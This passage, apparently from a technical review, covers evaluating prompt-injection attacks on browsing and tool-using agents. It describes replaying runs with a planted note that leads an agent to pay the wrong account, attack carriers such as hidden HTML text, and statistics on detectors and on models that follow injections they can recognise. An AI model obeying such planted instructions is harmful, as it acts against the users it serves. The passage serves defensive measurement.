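Suppose an agent reads a stray note at step 5 and pays the wrong account at step 12. The evaluator could restore the run just after step 5 and continue it ten times with the note and ten times with a placebo. If the agent pays the wrong account nine times with the note and once with the placebo, the note's content almost certainly matters. If the counts are six and four, chance could easily explain the difference. The evaluator could then present the same note as coming from a different source, to test whether the agent trusted it because of where it seemed to come from.

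The agent's restored history and the database must be consistent with each other. If the agent has already changed the payee in the database, removing the note from its history leaves that change unexplained. The evaluator should either go back to a point before the note had any effect or undo the database change as well as removing the note.

Restoring a run exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored runs diverged from the originals because the saved states did not include the position in the random number sequence. The problem showed up only when they compared a restored run with the original or with one rebuilt by repeating the original's recorded steps. Comparing the restored copies with one another would have missed it.

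In a second environment, AppWorld, copying back the saved files at first had no effect. The program kept using a database in memory and gave no error.

Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model. They could compare four pairs of responses, and none matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, and the provider may have ignored the seed. Without exact replay, the evaluator has to continue each version many times and compare failure rates.

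The number of runs needed rises quickly if the aim is to explain an agent's failures in general. Pakhomov and Nijkamp outline a study, which they have not run, with 288 saved states from 144 tasks and three continuations of each version. Comparing just two versions would take 1,728 continuations and could reliably detect only differences of at least about 8 to 10 percentage points. With 36 to 48 states, the difference would have to be around 20 points or more.

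## Telling attacks from harmless content with detectors

Replaying each of thousands of failed runs dozens of times is impractical. An evaluator can instead run a detector over everything the agent read to label each item as an attack or as harmless. Some detectors are small classifiers trained on examples of both. Others are general-purpose language models used as judges and prompted with a description of what to look for. Most classifiers give each text a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text, so evaluators need to know both a detector's detection rate (the share of attacks it flags) and its false-positive rate.

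### Shortcuts

If the harmless examples in a test are office emails and the attacks are web pages, a detector can get a perfect score by telling emails from web pages. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied this problem with 18 datasets, most of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models and measured how often a malicious prompt scored higher than a harmless one. With Llama-3.1-8B, this happened 99.6% of the time when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 91.2% of the time when the test dataset was left out of training. Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so the shortcut was available. Some of the drop may come from new kinds of attack in the unseen datasets, so it does not measure the shortcut's effect exactly.

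Detectors can also use single words as shortcuts. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) looked for words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, such as "ignore". They then had GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and checked the results by hand. The resulting test set, NotInject, has 339 sentences. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged all but three of them, and ProtectAI's second detector flagged 43%.

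Li and Liu compare these results with random guessing, which would pass half the sentences. But every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never flags anything would score 100%. LlamaGuard 3 passed 99.7% of the sentences but caught only 28% of the attacks in Li and Liu's other tests.

To train a better detector, they fed an early version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. No single token can be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. Retraining the detector with 1,000 added harmless texts built from those tokens raised the share of NotInject it classified as harmless from 64% to 87%. Earlier sections call this detector PIGuard. Its developers renamed it because of licensing issues, according to its model page, *PIGuard*.

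Newer detectors still have trouble with harmless text that resembles an attack. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes one that had an F1 score above 0.98 on held-out data but blocked about a third of a set of harmless security-related texts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of flags that are correct).

Detectors can also use a page's structure as a shortcut. Attackers often hide instructions in HTML comments, invisible text or hidden form fields, but ordinary sites use all of these legitimately. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), a set of 14,719 pages, therefore includes harmless versions of these elements in both attacked and clean pages. Across more than 20 models, balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless pages that a detector passes) was 90.2% on pages with none of the added elements and 81.2% on pages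 with three. Adding more made little further difference.

The paper concludes that many models misclassify complex pages as malicious. But balanced accuracy also falls if the extra elements make attacks harder to detect, so settling this requires separate false-positive and false-negative rates. Tests of BrowseSafe's own detector provide better evidence of a shortcut. Its F1 fell from 0.905 to 0.863 when training left out the type of attack being tested, and to 0.788 when training left out the attack's location on the page. The detector had apparently learned where attacks usually appear as well as what instructions they contain.

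In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched harmless and malicious text by category, such as comments, emails and image captions, but the two sides still came from different sources. For example, the malicious comments came from WASP's attacks and the harmless ones from copies of Reddit and GitLab. To check whether style explained the caption results, the researchers regenerated the harmless captions with the model that had produced the malicious ones. No detector flagged any of the new captions.

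Most of the detectors the researchers tested depended on explicit instructions in the attack. Detection rates ranged from zero to 8% on attacks without explicit instructions. When the researchers rewrote WASP's attacks to remove these instructions but keep the intent, the detection rate of the judge PromptArmor fell from 70% to 36%.

Text detectors caught about 1% of pop-up attacks, while GPT-4o caught 75% from screenshots. However, the benchmark's harmless screenshots show pages without pop-ups, so GPT-4o may just have been detecting pop-ups. Testing it on harmless pop-ups of the same size would show whether it can tell them from attacks.

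### Pages that differ only in the injection

*BrowseSafe++*, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, pairs each attacked page with a clean copy of itself, so the two don't differ in topic or source. Of its 38,675 pairs, 32,187 use injections found on live websites, and the rest use injections from the original BrowseSafe. The researchers work at Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, and at two universities.

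They started with pages that Perplexity's browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, and built the pairs as follows:

1. An existing detector and a list of suspicious text patterns picked out about 1.15 million pages.
2. After removing duplicates, three models each voted twice on whether a page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent. Pages with at least four of the six votes stayed in, which left 58,036.
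3. A model rewrote the surrounding page to remove private information and real names, without changing the injection.
4. The researchers made one copy with the injection and one without, and produced four views of each: HTML, Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), an accessibility tree and a screenshot.
5. Automatic checks confirmed that the injection appeared in every view of the attacked page and that the clean page looked harmless in every view.

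Sixteen models then classified the 18,350 test pages in the three text views. The table shows some of the results, with detection rates calculated from the published figures.

| Detector | Harmless pages flagged, range over three text views | Attacks detected, HTML | F1, HTML |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4–7.4% | 98% | 98.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.8–15.1% | 97% | 91.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.1–21.2% | 98% | 89.3 |
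| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.0–27.6% | 99% | 88.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.8–4.8% | about 80% | 86.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9–71.1% | 98% | 73.9 |

Apart from BrowseSafe-Guard, GPT-6 Astra has the highest F1, but it flags about one harmless page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 flags only about one in 25 but misses a fifth of the attacks. Choosing between them by F1 would be a mistake if one kind of error, false alarms or misses, is much more harmful than the other.

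Refusals can also change the result. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 42% of attacked HTML pages and 18% of clean ones. Its false-positive rate was 6.5% on the pages it answered, or 23.6% if each refusal counts as a flag.

Perplexity built the benchmark and trained BrowseSafe-Guard, the detector that scores best on it. BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on 29,500 pairs produced by the same process as the test pairs, while the other models received only a prompt. Its lead therefore shows the value of training on similar data and may not carry over to another company's pages. The benchmark's injections are dated, so a harder test would be to train on the older ones and evaluate on the newer ones.

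Training on pairs removes one shortcut. BrowseSafe-Guard learned both to classify each page and to score an attacked page higher than its clean copy. The two pages have the same topic and layout, so the detector can't use either to tell them apart. But the clean copy has nothing in place of the injection, so the detector could still learn to notice inserted text. A model rewrote the surrounding page but not the injection, so their styles may differ, and in 24% of pairs the injection and the page are in different languages.

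The benchmark also has no version with a harmless stray instruction, such as a forgotten note, so its false-positive rates measure how often a detector flags ordinary pages, not how well it tells such instructions from attacks. Heimann and colleagues' contracts showed that harmless additions alone can raise a detector's scores.

The selection process for the benchmark's pages probably makes detection look easier than it is. It excluded any injection from a live site that both the original detector and the list of patterns missed, or that received fewer than four of the six model votes. GPT-5.5 was one of the voting models and also one of the models tested.

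The same injection can be easier to detect in one view than in another. GPT-OSS 20B detected 74% of attacks in its best text view and 88% in at least one of its three text views. An evaluator who counts a detection in any view will also get the false alarms from all three. Detecting attacks in screenshots can be much harder. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 was 78 on the accessibility tree but 38 on screenshots.

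### Following an attack that the model can identify

Chen and colleagues also had 15 of the models carry out the user's task on the attacked pages. The models followed the injection in 11,035 cases. In 74% of these cases, the same model had flagged the page in the separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 16%, and GPT-6 Astra on 2%.

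This shows that being able to identify an attack when asked doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it during a task, though the ability may still help. Many of these models flag nearly all attacked pages, so most of the pages on which they follow an injection will be ones they flag, even if recognition helps them resist. Measuring how much it helps would require comparing how often each model follows injections on the pages it flags and on those it misses.

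The definition of "followed" is also broad, because a judging model counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including a change in the answer's tone or format. In a separate test on 1,024 tasks, the original injections achieved the attacker's full goal against Claude Sonnet 5 only 2% of the time.

If an investigator asks the agent's model after a failed run whether a page contains an attack, the answer is therefore poor evidence of what the agent recognised at the time.

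### When attacks are rare

Half the pages in BrowseSafe++ carry an attack, which makes flags look far more reliable than they would be in ordinary browsing. The detection rate D can be worked out from the accuracy A and the false-positive rate F. On balanced pairs, accuracy is the average of D and 1 − F, so:

D = 2A − 1 + F

On HTML, GPT-6 Astra has an accuracy of 91.1% and a false-positive rate of 14.3%, which gives a detection rate of about 96.5%.

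Now suppose, for illustration, that one page in 1,000 carries an attack. Among a million pages, 1,000 would carry attacks, and the detector would flag about 965 of them. It would also flag about 143,000 of the 999,000 harmless pages. Only 0.7% of its flags would be correct, so a person would have to read about 149 flagged pages to find one attack.

In general, if a share π of pages carry attacks, the share of correct flags is:

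πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this to three detectors on HTML. All three prevalences are assumed.

| Detector | Half of pages attacked | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 51% | 1.9% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 99% | 79% | 6.8% |

The real figures would also depend on how often the detector flags ordinary pages. The clean pages in BrowseSafe++ are edited copies of pages that had looked suspicious, so the false-positive rate on a random sample of the web could be higher or lower than on the benchmark.

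Accuracy is not a useful measure of a detector when one class is rare. In the email-security challenge data analysed in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), fewer than 1% of submitted attacks fully succeeded. A program that always predicted failure would therefore be more than 99% accurate without detecting any of the successful attacks.

False alarms also accumulate over a run. If GPT-6 Astra checked ten harmless pages and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of them 79% of the time. Liu and colleagues make a similar calculation for WAInjectBench, where their combined text detector wrongly flagged 2.5% of comments and issue reports. Pages contain an average of 6.7 of these, so the detector would wrongly flag about 15.5% of pages. Errors on similar text are unlikely to be fully independent, so both results are rough.

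### Detectors on an agent's own tool output

Much of what an agent reads is tool output, such as records, lists and confirmation messages, which looks nothing like a web page or an email. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on such output. To collect examples that were certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls that AgentDojo stores for each user task, without a model or an attack. This gave 339 outputs. The detector PIGuard gave the highest possible attack score to one that only confirmed a password update.

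False-positive rates ranged from zero to 79% on these outputs and from zero to 93% on outputs from τ-bench's customer-service tasks. Results on ordinary prose were a poor guide to results on tool outputs. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. If a single flag stopped the agent, this detector would block 69% of the tasks even with no attack present.

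To measure detection, Liu put attacks into AgentDojo's environments, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it had changed. An earlier attempt had searched the outputs for the attack's exact text, but AgentDojo adds line breaks to long passages, so the search labelled every output carrying one of the attacks as harmless. Anyone using text search to confirm exposure could make the same mistake.

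The table shows each detector's default false-positive rate on AgentDojo, then its detection rate on three benchmarks with the threshold set for 1% false positives. BIPIA is an older benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers about code.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Attacks detected, BIPIA | Attacks detected, AgentDojo | Attacks detected, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
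| PIGuard | 29.5% | 95% | 2% | 53% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 4% | 72% | 15% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 57% | 20% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 10% | 69% | 58% |
| Horizon Labs | 0.0% | 38% | 82% | 100% |

A team that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would get a detector that misses nearly every AgentDojo attack at that threshold. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs and most of the attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, though the latter appeared only as short prompts. In tool output, PIGuard detected 52% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training data and 56% of the others.

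Liu concludes that detectors work best on inputs whose form resembles their training data. This conclusion is convincing for PIGuard but less certain as a general rule, because only two of the 15 detectors had enough public training data to check it. Prompt Guard 2 also did fairly well on both agent benchmarks, although its documentation doesn't mention training on agent data.

The AgentDojo comparison also has a weakness, because its harmless and injected outputs seem to come from different calls. The set contains 585 harmless outputs and 432 injected ones, from three attack templates. These counts are three times 195 and 144, which add up to the original 339. The harmless outputs therefore seem to be 195 outputs that no attack can reach, each counted three times. The injected ones come from the other 144 calls, which return text that an attacker can change.

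This makes the detection rates in the table fragile, because a limit of 1% false positives depends on the scores of just one or two distinct outputs. It also means that the 195 outputs without attacks differ from the other 144 in more than the attack. The published rates imply that PIGuard, at its default threshold, flagged 20% of the 195 but about 42% of the clean versions of the 144. It flagged 73% of the 144 once they carried attacks. Only a comparison with the clean versions shows that more than half of those detections could have happened without an attack.

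Liu also tried two small general-purpose models as judges and told them what the user had asked for. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught 55% to 57% of AgentDojo's attacks and 54% to 78% of τ-bench's. BIPIA's injections requesting a harmless task unrelated to the user's request were the hardest kind to detect, though knowing the request might seem to help most with unrelated content. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93% of them, while no other detector or judge caught more than 39%.

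These injections are also the most similar to harmless stray instructions, such as a colleague's old note. A detector that treats the two alike will either flag the note as an attack or miss the injection.

### Sorting failed runs

In a benchmark where the evaluator planted the content, the record of what was planted where already gives the correct label, and using a detector instead only adds errors. Detectors are more useful for runs on live websites or in real inboxes, where nobody knows in advance which pages or messages carry attacks. Even there, a correct label shows only that the agent read an attack. If the agent failed, finding out whether the attack caused the failure still takes a matched control or a replay.

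Suppose 1,000 runs have failed, 100 of them after reading an attack, and GPT-6 Astra checks one page from each. At its BrowseSafe++ rates, it would flag about 97 attacked pages and 129 harmless ones. The results would link 23% of failures to attacks, when the true figure is 10%. If the detector's error rates are known, the evaluator can correct the total. With a share q of pages flagged, the estimated share that carry attacks is:

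π = (q − F) / (D − F)

In this example, the formula gives the true 10%. But if the false-positive rate on these pages is 20% and the evaluator assumes 14.3%, the corrected estimate will be 16%. The correction also can't show which individual labels are wrong.

A detector's false-positive rate may well be higher on failed runs than across all runs. If clutter both makes agents fail and triggers the detector, the detector will tend to label failures caused by clutter as attacks. This would be a serious error in a study meant to separate clutter from attacks, so the evaluator needs to measure the detector's error rates on failed runs from the same agent.

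People can estimate a detector's error rates by checking random samples of both flagged and unflagged pages. Checking only the flagged pages would never reveal a missed attack. They would need roughly 200 harmless pages to estimate a false-positive rate of about 14% to within 5 percentage points. When missed attacks are rare, finding enough of them takes a much larger sample of unflagged pages.

A detector can still save work as a first pass. In the example, people would read 226 flagged pages instead of 1,000 and miss three or four attacks. They should also read any page that the detector refused to classify or that got different results from different views or detectors.

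To classify a stray instruction, the reviewer also needs to know who could edit the page and, if possible, who wrote the text and when. If nobody can find out, "unknown" is a more accurate label than "noise" or "attack".
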